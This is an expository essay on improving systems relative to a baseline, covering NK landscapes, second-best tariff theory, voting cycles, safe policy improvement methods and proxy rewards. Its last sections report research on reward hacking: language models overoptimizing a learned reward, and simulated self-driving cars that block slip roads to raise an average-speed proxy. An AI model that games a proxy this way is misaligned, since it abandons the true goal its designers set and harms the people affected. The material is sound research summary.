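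Improving an option can also reduce support for it when people investigate before they choose. In an example with three states, Pease and Whitmeyer raise an option's payoff in one state and leave it unchanged in the other two. The probability that a person chooses the option falls from 82.5 to 75 per cent, because the higher payoff changes which facts are worth finding out, and what the person learns favours the alternative more often.

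## Theory: when step-by-step improvement fails

Suppose a machine has two switches, both off, and this setting is worth 5. Turning on either switch alone lowers the value to 4, but turning on both raises it to 9. An engineer who tries one switch at a time, and keeps a change only if it helps, will never get past 5.

The engineer's procedure fails here, but the aim of improving on the baseline does not, because an ameliorator who tries both switches together will see that the setting worth 9 beats the baseline and adopt it. Most of the classic objections to gradual reform are likewise objections to procedures. The aim itself fails when someone achieves a reliable improvement but should have wanted something else, or when the people involved have no consistent idea of what counts as better.

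### Systems with many peaks

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed the NK model in the late 1980s to study how interactions between parts create local optima. A system has N parts, each with two possible settings. Each part's contribution depends on its own setting and the settings of K other parts, and the modeller draws a random contribution for each combination of these settings. The system's value is the average of the N contributions. The two switches are a case with N = 2 and K = 1.

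When K is 0, each part has a best setting regardless of how the others are set, so improving one part at a time always leads to the single peak. When K is N − 1, changing any part alters every contribution, and neighbouring configurations have unrelated values. Each configuration then has a probability of 1/(N + 1) of being better than all N of its neighbours, which would make it a local optimum. A ten-part system of this kind has 1,024 configurations and, on average, about 93 local optima.

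*Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (Levinthal, 1997) applied this idea to firms. When a firm's attributes interact, the peak it finds depends on where it starts, so its form at founding has a lasting effect on its later form.

This is a problem for a firm that wants the best form. Whether it is a problem for an ameliorator depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a random setting of ten fully interacting parts, the probability that changing at least one part on its own will improve it is 10/11. But people seldom inherit random systems. If their predecessors have already tried changing each part on its own and found no improvement, the baseline is a local optimum and all ten changes will fail.

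Changing two parts at once often leads out of a local optimum. In this model, the chance that at least one of the 45 possible pairs beats the local optimum is about 80 per cent. Testing every pair takes 45 trials instead of the ten needed for single changes, and with 100 parts it would take 4,950 instead of 100. Trujillo, Banse and Beslon (2021), in *Simulating short- and long-term evolutionary dynamics on rugged landscapes*, simulated evolution on NK landscapes with both single mutations and inversions, which reverse a stretch of the sequence. The simulations accepted only improvements, but they didn't stay on the first peak. After a long wait, an inversion produced a better sequence, and a burst of further improvements followed.

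Jumping to a completely random setting also gets a system off a peak, but the wait for each further improvement grows quickly. If the present setting is the best of n random ones, the next has only a 1/(n + 1) chance of beating it, and it takes n more tries to have an even chance of finding a better one. After 1,000 tries, for example, an even chance takes another 1,000.

Another way off a peak is to let each part of an organization improve its own results. Suppose that two departments control one switch each and share the machine's value like this:

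| Switches on | Department 1 | Department 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Department 1's only | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Department 2's only | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Both | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

Department 1 turns on its switch to gain 0.5, which lowers the total to 4. Department 2 then gains 3.5 by turning on its own, and the total rises to 9. But if both switches together gave each department only 1.5, department 2 would still turn its switch on, and the total would settle at 3. A manager who then took over and judged every change by the total would turn off one switch and then the other, returning the total to 5. In a 2003 simulation study based on the NK model, Nicolaj Siggelkow and Levinthal found that firms whose divisions affected one another often did best by decentralizing for a time and then reintegrating. This gives up the guarantee that no step makes the firm worse, so the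 method suits an ameliorator only if the firm can tolerate temporary losses.

### When moving towards the ideal makes things worse

Reformers who can't test every combination may instead work out which conditions hold at the optimum and bring about as many of them as they can. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that this approach is unreliable. According to their theorem of the second best, if one of the conditions for an optimum can't be met, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy, and meeting more of them may reduce welfare.

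If one variable is stuck away from its ideal value, moving another to its ideal value can make the outcome worse. Suppose x and y are the distances of two variables from their ideal values, and the loss is x² + y² − xy. The loss is 0 when both variables are ideal. But if x is stuck at 10, the loss is 75 when y is 5 and 100 when y is 0. This happens because of the interaction term, −xy, without which y = 0 would be best for any x.

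Engineers face the same problem when two faults cancel each other out. If a thermostat's sensor reads two degrees too high and users have learned to turn the thermostat up two degrees, an accurate new sensor will overheat the room.

The philosopher Schwarz asks whether the theorem proves that coming as close as possible to an unreachable ideal is not the best option. If closeness means distance in x and y, the formula gives a clear case, since y = 0 is closest to the ideal but y = 5 is better. Wiens (2020), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, argues that the theorem matters for choosing moral and political principles as well as for applying them.

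The standard market example is a small trading country that produces one good, X, and imports two others, Y and Z, at fixed world prices. It appears in Lipsey (2007), *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*. Suppose the country produces 300 units of X, every good has a world price of 1, and consumers spend a third of their money on each good. With free trade they would consume 100 units of each, and welfare, measured as the cube root of the product of the three quantities, would be 100. Now suppose a lobby keeps the tariff on Z at 100 per cent, and the government returns all tariff revenue to consumers.

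| Tariff on Y | Units of X | Units of Y | Units of Z | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 75 | 75 | 94.5 |
| 50% | 138 | 92 | 69 | 96.0 |
| 33% | 133 | 100 | 67 | 96.1 |
| 0% | 120 | 120 | 60 | 95.2 |

If the tariff on Y starts at 50 per cent, removing it lowers welfare from 96.0 to 95.2, although it leaves the country with one distortion instead of two. The tariff on Z already makes people buy too little Z, and they buy even less of it when Y becomes cheaper. Once the tariff on Y is below 33 per cent, this harm outweighs the benefit of a better choice between X and Y.

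A planner who compared welfare before and after each change would cut the tariff to 33 per cent rather than remove it. So the theorem still allows for improving a system, but it rules out judging a change by how closely the result resembles the ideal, which is Sen's point about the mixed wines.

The same reasoning applies to competition. Hemel (2017), in *Monopoly Power, Political Power, and the Market for Bads*, considers a merger between two producers of a good that harms third parties, in a country that cannot tax the harm. If a glass of beer costs 1 to make and does 1 of harm to others, a competitive price of 1 encourages people to drink too much, while a monopolist who charges 2 makes them pay the full cost, including the harm. An authority that blocks the merger to protect competition may reduce welfare. The US Justice Department faced a similar question in 2015, when two giant brewers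 wanted to merge.

### Rules for piecemeal reform

Economists responded by looking for partial reforms that always help. In *Price Distortion and Economic Welfare*, Foster and Sonnenschein (1970) studied an economy with a single consumer and asked when an increase in taxes or subsidies would reduce welfare. They first needed conditions under which a given set of taxes determines what the consumer ends up with, since otherwise the same taxes could lead to either a better or a worse result, and they found the necessary conditions "stringent".

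*Steepest Ascent Tariff Reforms* (Raimondos-Møller and Woodland, 2006) summarises two rules for tariffs that came out of this research. The more general rule is to cut all tariffs by the same proportion. This raises welfare in an economy with one household as long as a higher level of welfare requires goods worth more at world prices. The other rule, called the "concertina" rule, is to cut the highest tariff.

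Hatta (1977), in *A Recommendation for a Better Tariff Structure*, proved that reducing the highest tariff to the level of the second highest raises welfare in a small country where tariffs are the only distortion. His proof requires that:

- no good is inferior, meaning that people buy less of it as they get richer;
- the good with the highest tariff is a substitute for every other good, in both consumption and production;
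- the goods that the country does not trade are also substitutes for all the others.

In the example, both rules work if the lobby gives way. Halving the two tariffs, from 50 and 100 per cent to 25 and 50, raises welfare from 96.0 to 98.6. Cutting only the tariff on Z, to 50 per cent, raises it to 98.1. But neither rule helps the planner while the tariff on Z is fixed, which is the case the theorem covers.

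The assumption about substitutes also matters. If Y and X are used together, like a printer and paper, cutting the tariff on Y increases purchases of X, and the tariffs have already made people buy too much X. Lipsey notes that the best tariff on Y is then higher than the fixed tariff on Z. Following the concertina rule would mean cutting the tariff on Y to the level of Z's, and the last part of that cut would reduce welfare.

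People can also read too much into the concertina rule. Neary (1997), in *Pitfalls in the theory of international trade policy*, argues that it justifies cutting high tariffs but not moving towards a uniform rate, and especially not raising low tariffs. Raising a low tariff may still help in a particular case, but only a calculation for that economy can establish this. For example, with the tariff on Z fixed at 100 per cent and no tariff on Y, introducing a 33 per cent tariff on Y raises welfare from 95.2 to 96.1.

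Lipsey rejects all general rules of this kind. They usually cover one type of distortion, such as taxes, and leave out monopolies, pollution and poor information. Nearly all of them depend on assumptions about which goods are substitutes. They also leave out technological change, although a slightly lower growth rate could eventually cancel any gain in efficiency. Arnold Harberger had argued in 1971 that a planner need only look at activities that are both distorted and responsive to the policy, and that these are few. Lipsey replies that close to 100 per cent of the economy is distorted, and that only case-by-case evidence can show how far a policy's effects spread.

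If Lipsey is right, the problem affects the aim of improvement as well as the step-by-step procedure. An ameliorator needs confidence that J(x) > J(b), and side effects in distant markets may make that impossible when J measures the welfare of a whole society. But the optimizer is in a worse position. Lipsey argues that when firms innovate under uncertainty, nobody can even define the efficient allocation in advance.

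Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that a government that does not know which way to change policy should keep to the rule that would be best without other distortions, because a small move in the wrong direction would lose more welfare than one in the right direction would gain. This assumes that welfare falls faster and faster as policy departs from the rule. Lipsey objects that the fall eventually slows down. But by his own formula, with no tariff on Z, this happens only when the tariff on Y exceeds about 106 per cent, so his objection matters little for small departures from free trade.

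Lipsey advises making piecemeal improvements in specific situations, using theory, evidence and judgement. He thinks this works best when the goal is narrower than everyone's welfare, such as cutting emissions by a given amount at the lowest cost, because people can then check predictions against results. Such checks are usually possible for an engineered system with a measurable output.

### Votes that depend on their order

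A single person who compares every change by the same J can get stuck, but can't end up below the starting point if the comparisons are accurate. A group can. Hazelrigg (2007), in *Continuous Improvement Processes*, a guest editorial in the *Journal of Mechanical Design*, imagines three engineers who vote on changes A, B and C to a product that they already like. The following rankings produce all the votes he describes, with "none" standing for the present design:

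| Engineer | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| First | A, none, B, C, AC, BC, ABC, AB |
| Second | AB, A, none, B, C, AC, BC, ABC |
| Third | B, none, C, AC, BC, ABC, AB, A |

Suppose someone proposes A first. The first two engineers vote for it. The second and third then vote to add B, and the first and third vote to add C. Each change passes two to one, but all three engineers prefer the original design to the result.

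If someone proposes B first, it loses. The group then adopts A and rejects C, so it ends with A alone. In Hazelrigg's story, the result differs only because one engineer dropped her pencil and a colleague spoke before her.

Even that result isn't stable, since B would win if anyone proposed it again. With these rankings, the engineers could also go in a circle. After adopting all three changes, they would vote unanimously to remove A, then B, then C. They would then be back at the original design after six votes, even though a majority saw each one as an improvement.

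Hazelrigg attributes the problem to Arrow's impossibility theorem, under which no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person decides everything. He adds that examples with good outcomes are harder to construct than examples with bad ones, which is an overstatement. If three people rank three options at random, majority votes form a circle in one case in 18, although circles become more common with more options. If the engineers agree to judge designs by one measure, such as cost per year of service, their votes can't form a circle.

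His main remedy is a double test, in which the group accepts a change only if it prefers the result to both the current design and a fixed baseline. The group updates the baseline only when everyone agrees that a new design is better. In the example, the group adopts A, which beats the original design by two votes to one. It then rejects B, because a majority prefers the original design to A and B together. The test prevents the slide to a design that everyone dislikes, but the third engineer still gets the design he likes least.

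Hazelrigg also recommends considering the changes in bundles and using the Borda method, in which each person gives 0 points to the worst option, 1 to the next, and so on. The original design then gets 17 points, A gets 13 and all three changes together get 3. So the Borda method keeps the original design, whereas the double test changes it. The aim itself is the problem for a group like this, because "better than the baseline" has no single meaning until the engineers agree on how to decide.

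### Irreversible steps, fixed costs and delay

Comparing a change with the baseline can also mislead a planner who cannot undo the change. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher pointed out in 1974 that an irreversible decision has an extra disadvantage, because it removes the chance to act on later information. Suppose a change will, starting next year, either gain 3 a year for ever or lose 2 a year for ever, with equal probability. If the planner divides each gain or loss by 1.1 for every year until it arrives, the two outcomes are worth +30 and −20 today.

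| Decision | Average value |
|---|---|
| Make the change now, with no way back | 5 |
| Wait a year for evidence that settles the question | 13.6 |
| Make the change now and undo it after a year if it fails | 14.1 |

Adopting the change now is better than never adopting it, but if the change is irreversible, waiting is better still. An ameliorator who demands high confidence would wait, because a 50% chance of success is far too low for them. Manski's complaint that such demands favour the existing arrangement is therefore weakest for irreversible changes, but it is justified when a change is easy to undo, as in the last row.

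If evidence comes only from trying a change, waiting is useless, but a small trial keeps most of the options open. If the planner irreversibly changes one tenth of the system, and extends the change a year later only if it has worked, the average value is 12.8. This assumes that changing a tenth shows how changing the whole would work, which may not be true where people have to change together. No government can test driving on the other side of the road with a tenth of its cars, and Sweden moved all its traffic from left to right on a single day in 1967.

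Small trials don't protect a system that a single misstep can destroy. If each step has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying it, the chance of destruction over 1,000 steps is 63 per cent. To limit the total risk to 1 per cent over 20 steps, an engineer can allow only about 0.05 per cent per step. Establishing such a low risk with 95 per cent confidence takes about 6,000 trials without a failure, which nobody can carry out on the only copy of a system. The engineer would need replicas, a reliable simulation or a physical argument that the failure can't happen. Large redesigns face the same problem, usually to a greater degree, because people know less about arrangements far from the present one.

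Amelioration fails as an aim when the baseline itself is heading for ruin. Suppose an old dam has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year. A repair that reduces this to 8 per cent raises the chance of the dam lasting 20 years from 12 per cent to 19. A new dam with an annual risk of 0.1 per cent would have a 98 per cent chance of lasting that long. The repair meets every condition for amelioration, but it would be absurd to stop there. The owners need a threshold for acceptable risk, so satisficing is the right aim, or amelioration at least needs a lower limit on what counts as enough.

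Fixed costs create a different obstacle. Retraining staff or recertifying an aircraft may cost nearly as much for a small change as for a large one. Suppose that ten steps would each gain 10, and that introducing any change, large or small, costs 12. No single step is worth taking, so the baseline looks like a local optimum, but making all ten changes together yields a net gain of 88. This is a failure of the step-by-step procedure, and an ameliorator can avoid it by bundling changes, as Hazelrigg recommends for other reasons. However, if the result is bad, nobody can tell which of the ten changes caused it, which is the same drawback Popper saw in large plans.

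Small steps also take time. If a known arrangement would gain 100 a year at once, approaching it in ten annual steps of 10 gains 550 over the first ten years instead of 1,000. Whether the delay is worth accepting depends on how certain the large gain is. If a failed leap would lose 500 over the same ten years, the leap has the higher average gain only when its chance of success is above 70 per cent. An ameliorator who is confident of the large gain can take the leap, since it also improves on the baseline. Aiming at improvement is a mistake only if it leads someone to settle for the first 10 when the other 90 is also available, as it is for Sniedovich's bank depositor.

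### Where small steps are enough

In some systems, small improvements do lead to the optimum. The best-known case is a concave objective, one whose graph never lies below the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose y is better than x. Moving a fraction t of the way from x to y then gives:

J((1 − t)x + ty) ≥ (1 − t)J(x) + tJ(y) > J(x)

This holds however small t is, so whenever something better exists, a small step towards it is an improvement. A position that no small step improves must therefore be the best one. The argument works only if the intermediate positions are available, so it doesn't cover switches that are only on or off.

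When the objective is concave, an ameliorator can also calculate an upper limit on the remaining gain. The limit is the steepest slope available from the present position multiplied by the distance to the optimum. If that slope is 0.2 per unit and no option is more than 10 units away, the remaining gain is at most 2, and the ameliorator can decide whether that justifies further work.

Full concavity isn't necessary if there is only one peak. Raimondos-Møller and Woodland describe a government that keeps changing its tariffs in the direction that raises welfare fastest. They assume a unique local maximum, so the path ends at the global one, which is free trade for a small country. As in Ahmad and Stern's tax reforms, the government needs only local information at each point. But on some landscapes with one peak, a sequence of single improvements takes a number of steps that grows exponentially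 with the number of parts.

Potential games, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined in 1996, extend the idea to many players who each pursue their own payoff. When one player alone changes strategy, a single function, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Every improvement a player makes this way raises the potential, so if the number of options is finite, the players must eventually reach a position where nobody can gain by changing alone.

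That position may not be good for the group. Suppose ten drivers choose between a long road that always takes 10 minutes and a short road that takes as many minutes as it has drivers. If all ten start on the long road, they spend 100 minutes in total. They switch one after another until nine are on the short road and the total is 91. The best division is five on each road, with a total of 75, but if the drivers started there, their individual improvements would raise the total to 91. A toll can correct this by charging each driver on the short road for the delay they impose on the others. The potential then matches the total travel time, and selfish switching stops when five drivers are on the short road.

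A third structure is diminishing returns. Suppose an engineer can add k sensors to a building, more sensors never reduce coverage, and each sensor adds less the more there are already. The greedy method adds whichever sensor helps most at the moment and never removes one. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that it achieves at least this share of the largest possible gain:

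1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63 per cent

The proof starts from the fact that, at any stage, adding all k sensors of the best set would close the remaining gap. At least one of them would therefore close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. Each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, so k steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap.

For example, suppose sensor P covers rooms 1 to 3, Q covers rooms 4 to 6, and R covers rooms 2 to 5. With two sensors to place, the greedy method starts with R and then adds P or Q, for a total of five rooms. The best choice, P and Q, covers six. For k = 2, the greedy method is guaranteed to cover at least 75 per cent as many rooms as the best choice, and here it covers 83 per cent.

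The bound also applies to a building that already has sensors, if the gain is measured from that baseline. An ameliorator who keeps adding the most useful sensor therefore never falls below the baseline and gets at least 63 per cent of the best improvement possible with k additions. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share for coverage problems in general, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. With the two switches, returns increase instead of diminishing. Changing the first loses 1 and then changing the second gains 5, so the greedy method never makes the first change.

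## Trials in simulation and on historical data

Researchers who simulate a system know the true value of every policy in it, so they can check how often a method improves on the baseline. They can also repeat a trial thousands of times and study the worst runs, which would be impossible in a real hospital. In most of these trials, staying close to the baseline worked well when records were scarce or the objective was only a proxy. The methods usually performed much better than their formal guarantees.

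### Keeping the baseline where records are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a method for designers who have only records of the baseline in use. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in the records in each state. If an action appears fewer than N times in a state, the new policy must take it there exactly as often as the baseline does. SPIBB optimizes everything else as if the estimated model were correct.

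For example, a delivery robot's baseline at some junction might turn left 50 per cent of the time, go straight 30 per cent, turn right 15 per cent and turn back 5 per cent. If the records contain few right turns and few turns back, SPIBB keeps these at 15 and 5 per cent. It gives the remaining 80 per cent to whichever of left and straight looks better. A second version lets the robot take the rarely recorded actions less often than the baseline does, but never more often, so it can stop turning back if the few recorded attempts went badly.

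For the first version, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most:

[4V/(1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) × ln(2nm × 2ⁿ/δ)] − estimated gain

V is the largest possible total reward or loss, n is the number of states, and m is the number of actions. The estimated gain is how much better the new policy does than the baseline in the estimated model. Raising N shrinks the first term but leaves fewer decisions to improve, and with a high enough N the method returns the baseline.

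The bound for plain optimization depends on the largest model error anywhere. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* notes that even in very small problems, some action almost always has no records in some state. SPIBB avoids this difficulty because the designer chooses N.

### Average runs and worst runs

In Laroche and colleagues' first trial, a simulated robot crosses a grid of 25 squares from one corner to the opposite one. It moves in its chosen direction 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips sideways or backwards. The baseline has a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 sets of records, used each method to train a policy on each set, and calculated each policy's true value. They reported the average over all runs and over the worst 1 per cent.

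Plain optimization beat the baseline on average but stayed far from the optimum, and more data sometimes made it worse. Its worst runs were very bad, at times even with very large sets of records. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large set contains them only once or twice. If one such attempt happened to go well, the estimated model predicts the good result with certainty, and the optimizer plans its route around it. SPIBB prevents this error, called the optimizer's curse, by following the baseline for rarely recorded actions. The second version of SPIBB beat the baseline even in the worst 1 per cent of runs and was one of the two best methods on average.

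The other was a method from Petrik and colleagues that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely recorded actions. It did very well with a penalty size of 0.003. At 0.002 or less it behaved like plain optimization, and at 0.004 or more the robot stayed in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, instead of going to the goal. Even at 0.003, some runs with few records ended far below the baseline. Laroche and colleagues could find the right penalty size because they knew the true values, which a designer with only records would not know.

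The trials did not include Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm for baseline regret, which treats the effects of the baseline's actions as exactly known. The baselines in these trials took every available action some of the time, so the algorithm would have been the same as plain optimization.

SPIBB's caution was most useful when the baseline was already good. Laroche and colleagues generated random problems with 50 states and gave them baselines of different quality. When the baseline was only a tenth of the way from random behaviour to the optimum, plain optimization did better than SPIBB on small sets of records, both on average and in the worst runs, because almost any informed change was an improvement and SPIBB made too few. When the baseline was nine tenths of the way to the optimum, plain optimization came close to SPIBB on average, but only SPIBB avoided serious losses in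 the worst runs.

The source of the records matters too. Plain optimization on the grid became safe with 100 journeys recorded from a policy that acted at random, because every action appeared often enough. Few owners of a working system would let it act at random to collect such records.

The last trial used a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter. Positions and speeds vary continuously, which makes exact counts impossible, so Laroche and colleagues counted similar situations as partial matches. Over 300 runs, a standard learning network did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst tenth of runs got the lowest possible reward. The network with SPIBB beat the baseline on average for any N of 1 or more, and in the worst tenth of runs once N reached 8.

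The guarantee is too loose to explain these results. In the random problems, the total reward is never more than 1, but with N = 10 and δ = 0.05, the formula allows a loss of up to 236.

### A softer limit and a faulty assumption

With N = 10, SPIBB treats an action with nine records like an action with none. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* replaces the threshold with a budget for each state:

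sum over actions of (error of the action × change in its probability) ≤ ε

The error falls with the square root of the number of records, so if an action with 1,000 records has an error of 0.1, an action with 10 records has an error of 1. With a budget of 0.1, the new policy can move 50 percentage points of probability between two actions with 1,000 records each, but only 9 points from one of them to the action with 10 records.

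The paper proves a limit on how much the new policy can lose, but Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, found that the proof depends on an assumption that doesn't hold in general. It assumes that uncertainty grows slowly enough that the average error at the next step is less than 1/γ times the present error.

Scholl and colleagues' counterexample is a state from which the system moves to one of several others with equal probability; two are enough in most cases. If the records contain 1,000 visits to the first state, they contain about 500 to each of the next two, whose errors are therefore about √2, or 1.41, times as large. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05. They also checked the random problems used in earlier trials. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline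 and records for which the assumption held.

The method can still work well without the proof. Scholl and colleagues repaired the guarantee by requiring that, in every state, the new policy's actions earned on average at least as much in the records as the baseline's mixture. The loss is then at most εG/(1 − γ), where G is the largest possible total reward. They also tested a variant with no guarantee, which counts only increases in probability against the budget. In 10,000 runs on each of two problems, this variant did best of all the SPIBB methods, both on average and in the worst 1 per cent of runs. The repaired version did slightly worse than the original soft method.

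In Wet Chicken, one of the two problems, a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. The problem has only 25 positions and 5 actions. Scholl and colleagues used it to test how much data a useful guarantee requires. The baseline was worth 29.5, random paddling 20.7 and the best policy 43.1. They set the repaired method's budget to guarantee at least 21.5, barely better than random paddling.

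Scholl and colleagues calculated that, even for this weak guarantee, SPIBB would need about 1.8 million records of an action in a position before changing how often the boat takes it. Their formula gives about 2.1 million for the 5 per cent chance of error they state. Because SPIBB needed so many records, they left it out and compared two forms of the repaired method with DUIPI, an older method that estimates how uncertain each action's value is and avoids uncertain actions. The second form of the repaired method uses the variance of the recorded returns to calculate a tighter error bound.

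| Recorded steps | Repaired method, worst 1% | With tighter error, worst 1% | DUIPI, worst 1% | DUIPI's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

Only DUIPI guaranteed a real improvement on the baseline, and this took 500,000 steps, or an average of 4,000 for each action in each position. Its guarantee is also approximate, because it assumes that errors are normally distributed and ignores correlations between them. All the guarantees held in every run, so they were probably stricter than necessary.

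SPIBB also requires the designer to know the baseline's probabilities, which is unrealistic when the baseline is the judgement of doctors or call-centre staff. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* replaces them with the frequency of each action in the records. Its trials found little loss of performance compared with knowing the true baseline. The paper also proves a guarantee, which adds this term to the possible loss:

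[2R/(1 − γ)] × √[(3nm + 4 ln(1/δ′))/(2K)]

R is the largest reward in one step, K is the number of recorded journeys and δ′ controls the extra chance of error. With 50 states, 4 actions, R = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ′ = 0.025, reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 49 million recorded journeys.

Later work has mainly tried to get stronger guarantees from the same data. "More for Less" (2023), by Patrick Wienhöft and his colleagues, treats an action with many possible results as a series of steps with two possible results each. This avoids the factor 2ⁿ in SPIBB's formula, a factor that accounts for two thirds of the logarithm in Wet Chicken. "Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement" (2025), by Abhishek Sharma and his colleagues, allows changes only in states that the records cover densely. Its guarantee does not weaken as the total number of states grows, so it suits systems that spend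 most of their time in a few familiar situations.

### Pursuing a learned reward too far

All of these trials rely on the records containing the true reward. Developers of language models usually optimize a reward predicted by a second model, which is trained on people's judgements of sample answers. In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effects of optimizing such a proxy more and more strongly.

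Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller models to predict its judgements and used those predictions as the proxy. They then optimized a language model for the proxy, either by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score ("best of n") or by reinforcement learning. With both methods, the true reward, meaning the larger reward model's score, rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

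They described the true gain with two formulas:

best of n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and d measures how far the optimized model has moved from the original. d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Under the first formula, the gain falls to zero at twice the distance at which it peaks, and under the second, at 2.7 times that distance.

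Under the same formulas, stopping at half the distance to the peak gives 75 per cent of the largest possible gain with best of n and about 85 per cent with reinforcement learning. A designer who wants only a clear improvement can therefore stop well before the peak and lose little. Finding the peak takes occasional fresh judgements from people, because the designer cannot locate it by watching the proxy.

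Larger proxy models and more judgements made the peak higher. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning did not raise the true reward at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early. The language models were small by later standards, and the "true" reward was itself a model's prediction, so the exact curves may not apply to human judgements.

### Correlated proxies

Gao and colleagues described how the true reward falls, but their curves offer no guarantee in a new case. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee by comparing the optimized policy with a baseline, or "base policy". They define a proxy as a measure with a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the baseline visits. By their definition, "reward hacking" occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the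 baseline. This standard fits amelioration, because a policy far from the optimum still passes if it does no worse than the baseline.

One simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues has a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The true aim is to reduce everyone's travel time, and the proxy is average speed, which is correlated with that aim in ordinary traffic. But the cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the slip roads, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so observing them would not reveal that the correlation breaks down when cars block the slip roads.

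The guarantee is:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the baseline. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time. It is the sum, over every combination of state and action, of the squared change in that combination's share of time divided by its share under the baseline. The formula covers only policies whose actions the baseline also sometimes takes in the same state.

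The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder. Under the baseline policy, the remainder has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². A new policy can raise the remainder's mean only by changing how much time is spent in each situation, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this rise to √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that limit must therefore come from the true reward.

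Applying the formula to the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of the baseline's actions, gives a result much like the earlier bound on hidden harm. For a single decision, χ² is then 1/q − 1. If the proxy follows a normal distribution and r is 0.9, the guarantees are:

| Fraction q | Proxy gain | Largest gain from the remainder | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
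| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 4.34 | none |

Moderate selection again gives the best guarantee. The guarantee is cautious because it allows for the least favourable relation between proxy and true reward possible at that correlation. If the two were jointly normal, keeping the top tenth would gain 1.58 instead of the guaranteed 0.50. With a correlation of 0.7, keeping the top half would be the only choice that guaranteed a gain, of just 0.12.

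Laidlaw and colleagues turn the guarantee into a training method that maximizes the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². They prove that, for any correlation r below 1, there are problems in which a policy better than the baseline exists but the bound never rises above zero. In those problems the method keeps the baseline, which is safe but no improvement. The designer also has to know r, which nobody can calculate without some measurements of the true reward.

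Their penalty differs in two ways from the KL penalty that developers of language models commonly use. First, it rises much faster when a policy does something the baseline almost never does. Suppose a model gives a certain answer once in a billion times, and training raises this to once in a hundred. The KL divergence is then only about 0.15, while χ² is about 100,000. In "Catastrophic Goodhart" (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied this weakness of KL and proved that if extreme errors in the proxy are common enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty without being any more useful than the original model. The reward models they examined did not seem to have such errors.

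Second, the penalty applies to the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes patients, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the baseline at each decision gradually moved the patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can guarantee an improvement.

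They tested the penalties on traffic, a simulated pandemic, the diabetes patients, a chatbot and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
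| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

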